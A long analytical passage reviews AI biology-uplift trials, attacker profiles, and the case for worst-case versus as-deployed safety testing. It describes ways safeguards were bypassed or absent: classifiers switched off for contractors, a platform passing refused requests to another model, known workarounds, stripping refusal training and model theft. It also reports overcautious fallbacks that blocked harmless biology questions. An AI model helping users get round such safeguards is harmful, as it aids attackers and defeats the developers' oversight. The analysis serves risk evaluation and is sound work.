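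Some of the divergence may be unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of all kinds of treatments in social science.

### Four successes against five

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four in the model group and five in the internet group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on so few people. If two more people in the model group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, the model group's success rate would have been almost twice the internet group's, but the difference still would not have been statistically significant.

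Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be an increase from the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would be an increase to about 17%. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect, but they had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

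Low statistical power explains the lack of a significant benefit better than it explains why fewer people finished in the model group than in the internet group. By a standard approximation, the model group would have had fewer finishers only about one time in 12 if models had doubled the odds of finishing, and about one time in 80 if they had tripled them. A modest benefit could easily have produced this result by chance, but a very large one probably would not have.

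The results for the separate tasks appear to contradict the overall result. If success at one task had no connection with success at another, we could multiply the three success rates (for cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, in that order) to get the chance of completing all three:

With models: 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2.0%

With the internet alone: 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.2%

This calculation predicts a higher rate for the model group, but the observed rate was lower in that group (5.2%) than in the comparison group (6.6%). Both observed rates are much higher than the calculation predicts.

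The actual completion rates are higher than the product of the separate task rates because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Anyone who produced the virus must already have succeeded at cell culture, so including the cell culture rate counts that step twice. Leaving it out gives 2.8% for participants with models and 2.2% for those without. The rest of the difference probably comes from variation between people, since someone who is careful and learns quickly will tend to do well at every task. Hong and colleagues found that their statistical models predicted the results much better when they allowed for each participant's skill.

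The order depends on how many people succeeded at both of the harder tasks:

| | Assembled the DNA | Produced the virus | Did both | Expected to do both if unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model group (77 people) | 12 | 14 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Internet group (76 people) | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1.7 |

The model group had 26 successes at these two tasks and the internet group had 23, but the internet group's successes more often came from the same people. Models may have helped weaker participants produce the virus but not assemble DNA, which would have spread the successes over more people. However, the groups differed by only one finisher, which is far too little to support this explanation.

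Bad luck in this overlap can't explain the shortfall from the forecast. The model group would have needed 21 finishers to reach 27%, but only 12 of its members assembled the DNA correctly. Even if all 12 had also produced the virus, the success rate would have been 15.6%.

### Where the plan went wrong

Hong and colleagues decided how many people to recruit by simulating the trial with an assumed success rate for each task. Comparing those assumptions with the results shows where the expected benefit did not appear.

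| Task | Assumed rates (internet, models) | Assumed ratio | Observed rates (internet, models) | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 1.09 | 55%, 69% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 58.5%, 85.5% | 1.46 | 18%, 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 1.50 | 12%, 18% | 1.54 |

In cell culture and virus production, the benefit of models, measured as a ratio, was at least as large as the researchers had assumed. In DNA assembly, where they had assumed the largest gain in percentage points, the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

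Far more people also failed the two harder tasks than planned, with or without models. In DNA assembly, the internet group's success rate was 40 percentage points lower than assumed. Hong and colleagues suspect that the work was harder for novices than they had expected from expert advice and pilot tests. The low success rates reduced the uplift in percentage points even where models helped as much as planned in relative terms. In virus production, the success rate with models was about 1.5 times the internet group's. That ratio would have given an uplift of 21 points at the assumed success rates, but it gave only 6 points at the observed ones.

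None of these ratios is precise. The interval for DNA assembly runs from 0.42 to 1.69, which includes the planned 1.46. The lead in virus production is also fragile. The researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original threshold because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made this change after the trial but before learning who was in which group. Ten people in each group succeeded on an intermediate measure for the same task.

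### Errors in the models' advice

DNA assembly was also the task where participants' conversations showed models often recommending the wrong sequences and materials. To complete it, a participant had to make two different DNA molecules without a significant error. In the model group, 22 people made at least one correct or nearly correct molecule and 12 of them completed the task, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet group.

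Among participants who nearly finished, 45% of the model group (10 people) failed at the end, compared with 22% of the internet group (4 people). We would expect this if models gave beginners a mostly correct plan with a mistake they couldn't find. But with so few people, the difference could be chance.

Better advice on DNA assembly alone would not have closed the gap. If models had increased success at this task by the planned ratio of 1.46, about 21 people in the model group would have completed it instead of 12. A third of the original 12 also produced the virus. At that rate, seven of the 21 would have finished the core sequence, or 9.1% of the model group. That is 2.5 percentage points above the internet group, while forecasters had expected an uplift of 15 points.

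There is some reason to think better prompting could have prevented the errors. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a DNA assembly procedure over several rounds of laboratory experiments, so a model from the end of the trial period could contribute to this kind of work when it received regular results. But improving a procedure is different from helping a beginner choose materials from a long inventory, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial.

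Other evidence suggests that better prompting would have fixed only some of the errors. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, a leading model got about half of the questions wrong, even though experts had written the questions and included the relevant details. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, even trained biologists using a newer, helpful-only model wrote protocols with several critical failures. Neither task involved laboratory work, so poor laboratory technique can't explain these errors.

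A direct test would give experts the same models and inventory that the novices had and count how often they get a correct list of materials. Researchers could also study the novices' conversations to see which errors followed vague questions and which followed clear ones. This would be slow, and in a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversations among the problems that future trials will have to solve.

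### Practical skill

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is the best-known evidence that physical skill mattered, but the comparison is slightly biased against the models. Participants used several models, so their votes may have been split between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no close equivalent.

Participants' search records weakly support the same idea. In the internet group, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.62 times as high for each standard deviation of extra YouTube searches (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the model group, they were 1.08 times as high (0.52 to 2.30). Models may have replaced some of what people would otherwise have learned from videos, but the intervals overlap so much that the groups may not really differ.

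*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* makes the strongest claim about physical skill, which is that it is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people in biology. In its pilot at Los Alamos, nine of the ten participants got through the first day of their first attempt, but only four of those nine got through the second, when they had to grow the bacteria and start protein production. All four then completed the third day. Laboratory analysis failed to confirm the protein for one participant in each group who had completed every step.

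Hong and colleagues' results suggest, though, that physical skill isn't the whole explanation, because models didn't help least with the most hands-on work. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, which depends on keeping samples sterile and judging cells by eye. Models had no measurable benefit in DNA assembly. That task also requires careful handling, but much of it is a design problem that people solve at a computer.

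Practical skill and model error are also hard to separate. At Los Alamos, a chatbot that had no information about the volunteers' equipment told them to press a red button that didn't exist. An experienced technician would have ignored the instruction and found the right switch, but a beginner couldn't tell whether the mistake was the model's or their own.

### Questions written by experts

Hong and colleagues argue that people often treat scores on expert-written benchmark questions as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices, who may not know the technical terms or what to ask next.

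The two human trials also differ in who worded the questions. Zhang and colleagues' novices could paste the experts' questions into a model, while the laboratory participants had to describe any problem in their own words. Part of the larger uplift at the computer may therefore come from the experts' help in formulating the problems. Researchers could test this without a laboratory by showing novices the photographs and records behind a set of benchmark questions, having them write their own questions, and measuring how far the models' scores fall.

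Benchmarks also score each answer separately, while a laboratory task may require a series of correct decisions. Suppose a baker needs five pieces of advice to rescue a loaf, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The model would score 80% on a benchmark, but all five would be right only about 33% of the time. The baker can try again, as the laboratory participants could, but a second attempt helps only if the baker can tell which piece of advice was wrong.

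Question answering can be a poor guide to laboratory ability even when no novice is involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a 2025 study that tested agents on designing experiments with an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by running a tiny probe over it, and on operating the microscope and analysing the results. Models that were good at answering questions about the field were not reliably good at this work. A novice's poor prompting can't explain that result, although microscopy is very different from cell culture.

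### What the two trials suggest together

The main argument that physical work matters more than model version comes from comparing the trials. Safeguarded models made novices about 3.4 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, while models with the classifiers off raised success at a typical laboratory task by a factor of only about 1.42. Some other difference between the trials must have outweighed the model version, and the most obvious one is physical work.

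Chance is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The interval for the laboratory estimate ends at 2.62, and the interval for the computer-based trial starts at about 2.4, so they barely overlap. But "some other difference" could mean many things, because the trials had so little in common:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | At a computer | In a laboratory |
| Safeguards | On | Classifiers off |
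| What participants received | Detailed questions written by experts | A goal and an inventory |
| Participants | Ten people from mostly non-science backgrounds gave most of the answers | Mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields |
| Measure of success | Correct answers | Working biological products |

The two trials differ in five ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap in uplift. The students in the laboratory trial came from biological fields and may have needed less help from a model, which would have reduced the uplift even if the work had been on a computer. The difference in the safeguards row also matters less than it seems to, because switching the classifiers off gave only a small advantage on harmless tasks. The effect of physical work therefore didn't have to be large to outweigh that advantage.

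Each trial also contains a result that doesn't fit a division between physical and computer work. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit on the long virology task, which people did entirely at a computer, while the laboratory participants probably did benefit in cell culture. Physical work is still the most plausible single explanation for the contrast between the trials, but task details also matter within each setting.

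*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The trials can't show how fast either barrier is falling, because both took place in 2025 with models of the same generation. They support the narrower claim that models at that time helped novices more with written problems than with laboratory work.

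The commentary also identifies a combination that researchers have hardly studied, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning novices to plan a harmless task with or without a model, then randomly assigning each plan to either the novice who wrote it or a trained technician. If models helped much more when technicians did the work, the novices' lack of practical skill had been hiding the value of the advice. If models made little difference even then, the advice was probably the problem.

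### No laboratory trial yet with 2026 models

As of early October 2026, no published wet-lab uplift trial appears to have used models released in 2026. Anthropic's 2026 trial with Claude Mythos Preview ended with a written protocol rather than laboratory work. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that are more than a year old, and its findings about errors in DNA assembly are the most likely to be out of date. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems with specialised biology training that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. Better models might help less with hands-on skills such as keeping a culture sterile.

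The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Money is not the main reason for the delay, according to the METR post. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict a repeat of the trial with newer models. Once the forecasters knew the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their first forecasts were far too high, so they may now be staying too close to the 5.2% they had just seen. A repeat of the same size might not show whether they are right about 2026, because 7% of 77 people would be five or six finishers, and the original trial had four.

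## The conditions real adversaries would work under

A repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models would still test beginners working alone in a well-stocked laboratory, using models with the classifiers off. Some attackers might have similar skills, but few would have the same model, the same equipment and eight weeks to work.

A test can be compared with more than one kind of realistic adversary. Anthropic plans for two. One is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known weapon. The other is a better-resourced group, such as a team with expert backing, trying to make a new one. The four profiles below divide attackers more finely. They are simplified guesses about who might try, not descriptions of known groups.

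| Profile | Model | Skill in biology | Skill in prompting | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public product | Current, safeguarded | Little or none | Ordinary | Months | Little |
| Novice with an altered open-weight model | Slightly older, no working safeguards | Little or none | Ordinary | Months | Little |
| Trained biologist working alone | Either of the above, or a classifiers-off model through work | Laboratory experience | Varies | Months, perhaps around a job | Some, perhaps an employer's equipment |
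| Funded team | Any of the above, or a stolen model | Several specialists | A dedicated expert | Months or years | Staff and a laboratory |

The time column follows Anthropic, which assumes in its February 2026 Risk Report that making a biological weapon takes months. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or longer. Most trials give people hours or days. Anthropic isn't confident in its assumption about time, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It is also unsure how skilled attackers would be.

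### A novice with a public product

The trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the conditions real adversaries would face. Its novices could switch between several safeguarded public models, as an attacker could. However, they could also paste in expert-written questions, which an attacker would not have.

The safeguards are also out of date. Anthropic's three-group trial suggests that stricter safeguards can remove most of the benefit, so the old result may overstate what a novice could get from today's most protected products. It may still be about right for the least protected products, which an attacker would look for.

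### A novice with an altered open-weight model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't filter the answers or cut off the user. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the frontier by months. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated the gap in 2026, but only for cybersecurity tasks. An attacker who chooses an open-weight model therefore gets nearly unrestricted use of a slightly older system.

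If open-weight models followed the same path as Claude a year behind, they would still score well above human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports a score of 0.397 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, against the expert average of 0.221. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 a year later. An open-weight model might do worse than this in biology, and removing its refusal training might somewhat reduce its ability.

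These scores are a poor guide to how much an older model would help a novice. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 3.7 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Opus 4 helped novices more in Anthropic's planning trials. Novices with Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as people with only the internet, while those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high (63% against 25%). Every participant with Opus 4 still made critical errors. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Opus 4, gave a 1.7-fold uplift. A model only slightly behind the best one could therefore be much less useful for planning, although the trials were too small to measure the difference well.

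The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to these conditions for laboratory work. Its participants were beginners, and open-weight models may now have caught up with the mid-2025 models it used. The trial is least realistic about money, because participants had a stocked laboratory, working equipment and harmless materials, all of which a novice attacker would have to find. But an attacker could ask other people for help and wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

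### Frontier models with the filters off

Some people can use a frontier model without its classifiers and without altering anything. Anthropic exempts commercial customers whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger the classifiers. It vets these customers by hand, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions within large organisations to individual employees who need them. As of February 2026, one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers to people with US security clearances, on isolated government networks.

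Contractors had similar access with much weaker vetting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Claude. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors screened these workers, and many couldn't have stopped even an attacker with basic skills. Anthropic believes such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

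Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed something, but The Next Web reports that most of the conversations were short, whereas Anthropic expects a non-expert to need months of guidance.

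In a separate incident, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Access without classifiers is therefore not limited to laboratory trials, although there is no public evidence that an attacker has used it.

### A trained biologist working alone

Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial is the best test of this profile. The biologists who used a helpful-only Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

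Anthropic also had the model write the protocol by itself, with additional tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all of them scored at least as well as the typical biologist using the model. In the notation used earlier, M and A were almost equal on this written task, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' tests found large gaps between models and their users. The similarity could be partly due to chance, since there were only five attempts, or to the model's additional tools. But it suggests that trained users can put most of a model's knowledge into their protocols, and that most of the remaining errors come from the model.

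The trial provided a helpful-only frontier model and allowed 16 hours to work on a plan. A biologist working alone would probably not have such a model, but could spend months on the plan and test parts of it at the bench. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. No published trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists in a wet lab.

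There is some evidence of how scientists doing sensitive work actually get access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of research on viruses or toxins that could support weapons development. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their access varied:

- One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers confined this work to two of Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.
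- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour.
- One platform served dozens of life scientists and passed requests that Claude would refuse to another company's model.
- In the two toxin cases, the classifiers barely interfered.

The last result was by design, because Anthropic built those classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and the toxin researchers were working on new compounds that might also become medicines. The classifiers can therefore restrict a novice much more than a trained biologist. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 have broader restrictions on biology.

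Novices may be trying without appearing in these cases. Anthropic chose the most notable examples, which wouldn't include a novice who openly asks for a weapon and is refused. Anthropic also can't see what anyone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

### A funded team

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below its threshold for new weapons, which requires a model to substitute for scarce world-class experts. In April, the threshold had been the ability to "significantly help" such actors. Taken literally, the June statement appears to meet that wording, but Anthropic said in April that it did not read the wording literally, because many models would then have qualified by making scientists more productive.

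Anthropic's team trials come closest to this profile. In one, five teams planned a catastrophic attack on paper. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and someone highly skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, and the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan.

In a second exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic calls this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace specialist knowledge. However, if all six pairs had been equally good, generalist pairs would have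 taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

The graders also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is an expert estimate, not a measurement.

These exercises are too short, and they leave out the laboratory that a funded team could pay for. An unrestricted model is a more reasonable condition for this profile than for the other three. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

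### Whether novices or experts matter more

Two of the best-known attempts at biological attack involved people with scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that an experienced US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People who consider expert uplift more important also argue that experts should benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial shows beginners succeeding, people with more training may have been benefiting for years.

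The usual reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. The invented example below assumes a billion people without training in biology and a million trained biologists, of whom one person in a million tries to make a weapon. An early model triples a biologist's chance of success and doesn't change anyone else's. A later model also raises an untrained person's chance from one in a million to one in 10,000.

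| | Untrained people | Trained biologists |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that each succeeds without a model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected successes without a model | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Extra successes with the early model | 0 | 0.02 |
| Extra successes with the later model | 0.099 | 0.02 |

Both sides are right at different times. The early model adds danger only through the biologist, so a trial of novices would not detect it. The later model adds about five times as much danger through novices, even though each novice is still very unlikely to succeed.

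The extra danger from a group is Np(k − 1), where N is the number of people who try, p is each person's chance of success without a model, and k is the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. With these numbers, novices add more danger than biologists once k for novices exceeds 21. If biologists were ten times as likely to try, k for novices would have to exceed 201. Which group adds more danger therefore depends heavily on how many people in each group try, and no uplift trial can measure that.

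We can't settle the question from history either, because these attacks came before capable language models. If lack of knowledge kept novices out, past attackers would mostly be trained people, and a model might lower that barrier. Training also did not guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with a chemical agent instead.

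A factor of 21 is far above the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. If an attack needed nine separate tasks and the benefit compounded across them, the total would be about 23. But the trial's estimate for completing three tasks was only 1.32, so the benefit showed no sign of compounding.

The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. In its June tests, Anthropic found that the model performed better on scientific tasks for users with more expertise, and that its abilities declined quickly when users guided it badly. But several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview had independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned Anthropic that they might have this impression because people fail to notice errors outside their own field.

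Both findings could be true if the largest gains go to people between novices and specialists, such as a biologist working outside their speciality. That person can spot many bad answers but still has a lot to learn from good ones. The crop-disease exercise is weak evidence for this idea. A better test would give novices, generalists and specialists the same task, with and without a model.

### Why the average participant is a poor guide

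Trials usually report how much a model helps the average participant. Attackers are self-selected, and those who persist for months may be unusually determined or able. Suppose 95 of every 100 people in a trial would fail with or without a model, and a model raises the other five people's chance of success from 10% to 50%. The average success rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, an uplift of two percentage points. If attackers are like those five, the relevant uplift is 40 points.

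With 77 people in each group, as in the laboratory trial, this would produce about two successes with models and probably none without them. Researchers would almost certainly report no significant benefit. The ratio is a better guide here than the difference because it is five for both the whole group and its few able members, but two successes are too few to estimate it reliably.

Selection could also make a model matter less, because someone able enough to succeed half the time without a model might succeed only 55% of the time with one. Determination raises people's scores both with the internet alone and with a model, so the most motivated people may not gain the most from a model. In the laboratory trial, reasoning ability predicted success at cell culture about equally well with and without models.

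Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed where experts might expect failure. But it doesn't show how many equally determined people failed, and making explosives, unlike much biological work, doesn't involve keeping anything alive.

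Anthropic has judged trials by both the average participant and the best one. In the protocol trial, its threshold applied to the average number of critical failures. In a separate trial, ten biologists planned a catastrophic attack with Claude Mythos Preview. A single credible plan that relied heavily on the model's help would have met the standard, but none of them produced one.

The second standard suits a self-selected attacker better, but it depends on the trial including someone with enough talent. A group of ten would have about a 1% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-thousand talent for the task, and even the full 153 people in the laboratory trial would have had only about a 14% chance. Researchers could improve the odds by recruiting people who have already done well on similar tasks, paying them for success, and randomly giving half of them access to a model.

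## The case for testing the worst case, and the objections

No trial can recruit real attackers, and no one knows which kind of attacker will matter most. One response is to stop imitating attackers and test the most dangerous combination a developer can assemble, a helpful-only model prompted as skilfully as possible. If that combination can't do something dangerous, presumably nobody with a weaker model or less skill can either. The argument has four premises:

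1. Safeguards can fail, and people can remove them after a model's release.
2. Users and tools get better at drawing out a model's abilities.
3. Underestimating a model's danger costs more than overestimating it.
4. A helpful-only model with strong elicitation gives an upper bound on what anyone could achieve with that model.

Most of this holds up with qualifications, but the claim about an upper bound is false as it stands.

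### Safeguards can fail

During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, the logging was off too. According to The Next Web, nobody could find a suspicious exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report during those months. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks similar undiscovered problems are more likely.

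One objection is that a company can repair a model that runs on its own computers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, considers biological misuse of such models relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. Anthropic did contain a problem within 90 minutes of learning that contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. But it learned of the problem from an outside tip, and the contractors' route to the models was open for several weeks. Someone who had saved a good plan for an attack in that time would still have it. The first biological attack also might not be small. And no company can withdraw an open-weight or stolen model.

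A better objection is that safeguards often fail only partly. In Anthropic's three-group trial, novices with a known workaround did no better than those with a search engine. A helpful-only test would greatly overstate how much that workaround helped them. Its result would be much closer to what someone could do after stripping the refusal training from an open-weight model. Developers can't know in advance which failure will occur, so it makes sense to find out how bad a complete one would be.

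### Users and tools improve

People may take months to learn to use a model well, and outside developers may take months to build good tools for it. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed for this by calling for comprehensive retesting after six months of accumulated improvements to finished models, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version also called for comprehensive retesting after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods.

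However, testers can't use tools that nobody has built yet, so even the strongest elicitation today may miss what people can do with the same model next year. But a company can also retrain its classifiers or retire an old model, so it isn't obvious that users will find the safeguards easier to bypass over time.

Testers can partly deal with the first problem by rerunning old benchmarks on the same model whenever better tools appear. The second point doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their users can keep improving their methods and the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. So the case for strong elicitation before release is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

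### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a model would be dangerous without extra safeguards, *U* the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them, and *R* the cost of restricting a harmless one. If we assume that the safeguards work and that restricting a dangerous model has no cost, restriction is the better choice when:

*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *U*)

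If *U* is 99 times as large as *R*, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

The time needed to build safeguards strengthens the case for caution. Luca Righetti, who wrote the METR post about the laboratory trial, thinks recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for evidence of danger from a trial would have to rush its safeguards or delay its release. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before trials show a need for them, and to think in advance about which results would make them essential.

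The main objection is that needless restrictions can make a model much less useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, almost all biology questions fell back to an older model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The update was meant to let harmless questions through, so most of the earlier fallbacks were apparently unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

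Even after the update, Fable 5 passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Some of that research looks dangerous even when its purpose is medical. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. If restrictions delay a drug like this, patients may die without it, though nobody could identify which ones.

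Anthropic replies that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It has also started a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser safeguards, which should reduce *R*. These arguments concern how to respond to a test result. A developer can test a helpful-only model and still restrict only a narrow set of requests.

Testing the worst case can also count the same caution twice. Suppose a tester's best estimate of *p* is 0.6% and the threshold for restricting the model is 1%. The tester doubles the estimate to be safe and reports 1.2%, so the developer restricts the model. But the 1% threshold already allowed for the fact that underestimating *p* does more harm than overestimating it. Testers should label a worst-case result as a worst case and let whoever makes the decision weigh the harms of each error.

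Developers may be more likely to err in the other direction. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have an incentive to underreport biological risks or test for them too little, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. Requiring developers to test a helpful-only model with strong elicitation would give them less room to do so.

### Whether the result is an upper bound

In the earlier notation, the last premise is that M for a helpful-only model with the best prompting is at least as high as A for any user. But a person and a model can achieve more together than either can alone. In the invented example below, the model controls a robotic kitchen, and rescuing a batch of sourdough requires both finding out what went wrong and fixing it.

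| | Finds the cause | Fixes it, once the cause is known | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Baker alone | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Baker and model together | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The model scores 18% alone, but a person and the model together can score four times that, so the model's score is a poor guide to what they can do together. The trial by Zhang and colleagues provides weak evidence of the same effect, because novices with models slightly outscored the best model on one benchmark.

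The natural reply is to include skilled people in the worst-case test. Anthropic did this in its 2026 protocol trial, where trained biologists with a helpful-only model did about as well as the model alone. That is better evidence than a benchmark score, but other biologists could do better than the twelve in the trial.

A more basic problem with calling any test result an upper bound is that a failure shows only that these testers couldn't get the model to do the task. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate.

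A more recent example is the test of Claude Mythos 5.1 in which models and people design RNA sequences. The time limits were similar, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, argues that the people had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic limited the model to a million tokens, which the reviewers price at $50. They put a researcher's pay at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. At that rate, the two to three hours that people had would cost $300 to $750.

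The reviewers sensibly want Anthropic to give the model a larger budget or show how its score changes as the budget grows, though money is a crude measure of effort. If doubling the budget added ten points and doubling it again added only one, testers would have some reason to think they were near the model's limit on that task, at least with those tools.

Developers could also leave a safety margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the fixed number in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine the right size.

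Even a true upper bound may be too high to show that the risk is low. Righetti explains that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as evidence of low risk. Models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the helpful-only Claude Mythos 5 scored more than twice the expert average. Better elicitation could only raise that score, so it couldn't make the result more reassuring.

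Worst-case testing can still reassure when the strongest combination fails a task, such as writing a complete laboratory protocol. Tests of such tasks are slow and often need expert marking. The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 agree with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, but they complain that this judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organisation to check the judgement.

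The premise is more defensible if it is limited to the claim that testing a helpful-only model with strong elicitation and skilled users gives the best available estimate of what the model makes possible. A failure under those conditions is also much more reassuring than a failure with a bare prompt.

### Testing the product as deployed

A helpful-only test can't show whether a product's safeguards work. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on a dangerous task without safeguards and 0.10 with them, while another scores 0.50 either way. A worst-case test would rank the first model as more dangerous, but a member of the public could get far more help from the second. Supporters of testing products as deployed can reasonably say that these tests measure what most people will encounter.

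Their case has become stronger as models have become more capable, because there is now more for safeguards to withhold. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how companies now rely on safeguards to argue that their products are safe. It found decent published evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining how well they worked.

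A useful test of a deployed product has to include serious attempts to get past the safeguards. Otherwise, a high refusal rate may show only that the testers gave up easily. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers. In October 2026, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built an automated system to do this. The goal was for the system to match or exceed everything the paid outsiders had found, and Anthropic judged that it did.

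These results can go out of date quickly. Fable 5's classifiers blocked far less biology after the August update, so results from a July test would no longer apply to the product. Testing the public product also wouldn't have revealed the problem on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Developers need both kinds of test to estimate how much a model would help attackers overall. Let *D* be the uplift from the deployed product, *H* the uplift from a helpful-only model, and *f* the share of attackers who get past the safeguards completely. The average uplift is then:

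(1 − *f*) × *D* + *f* × *H*

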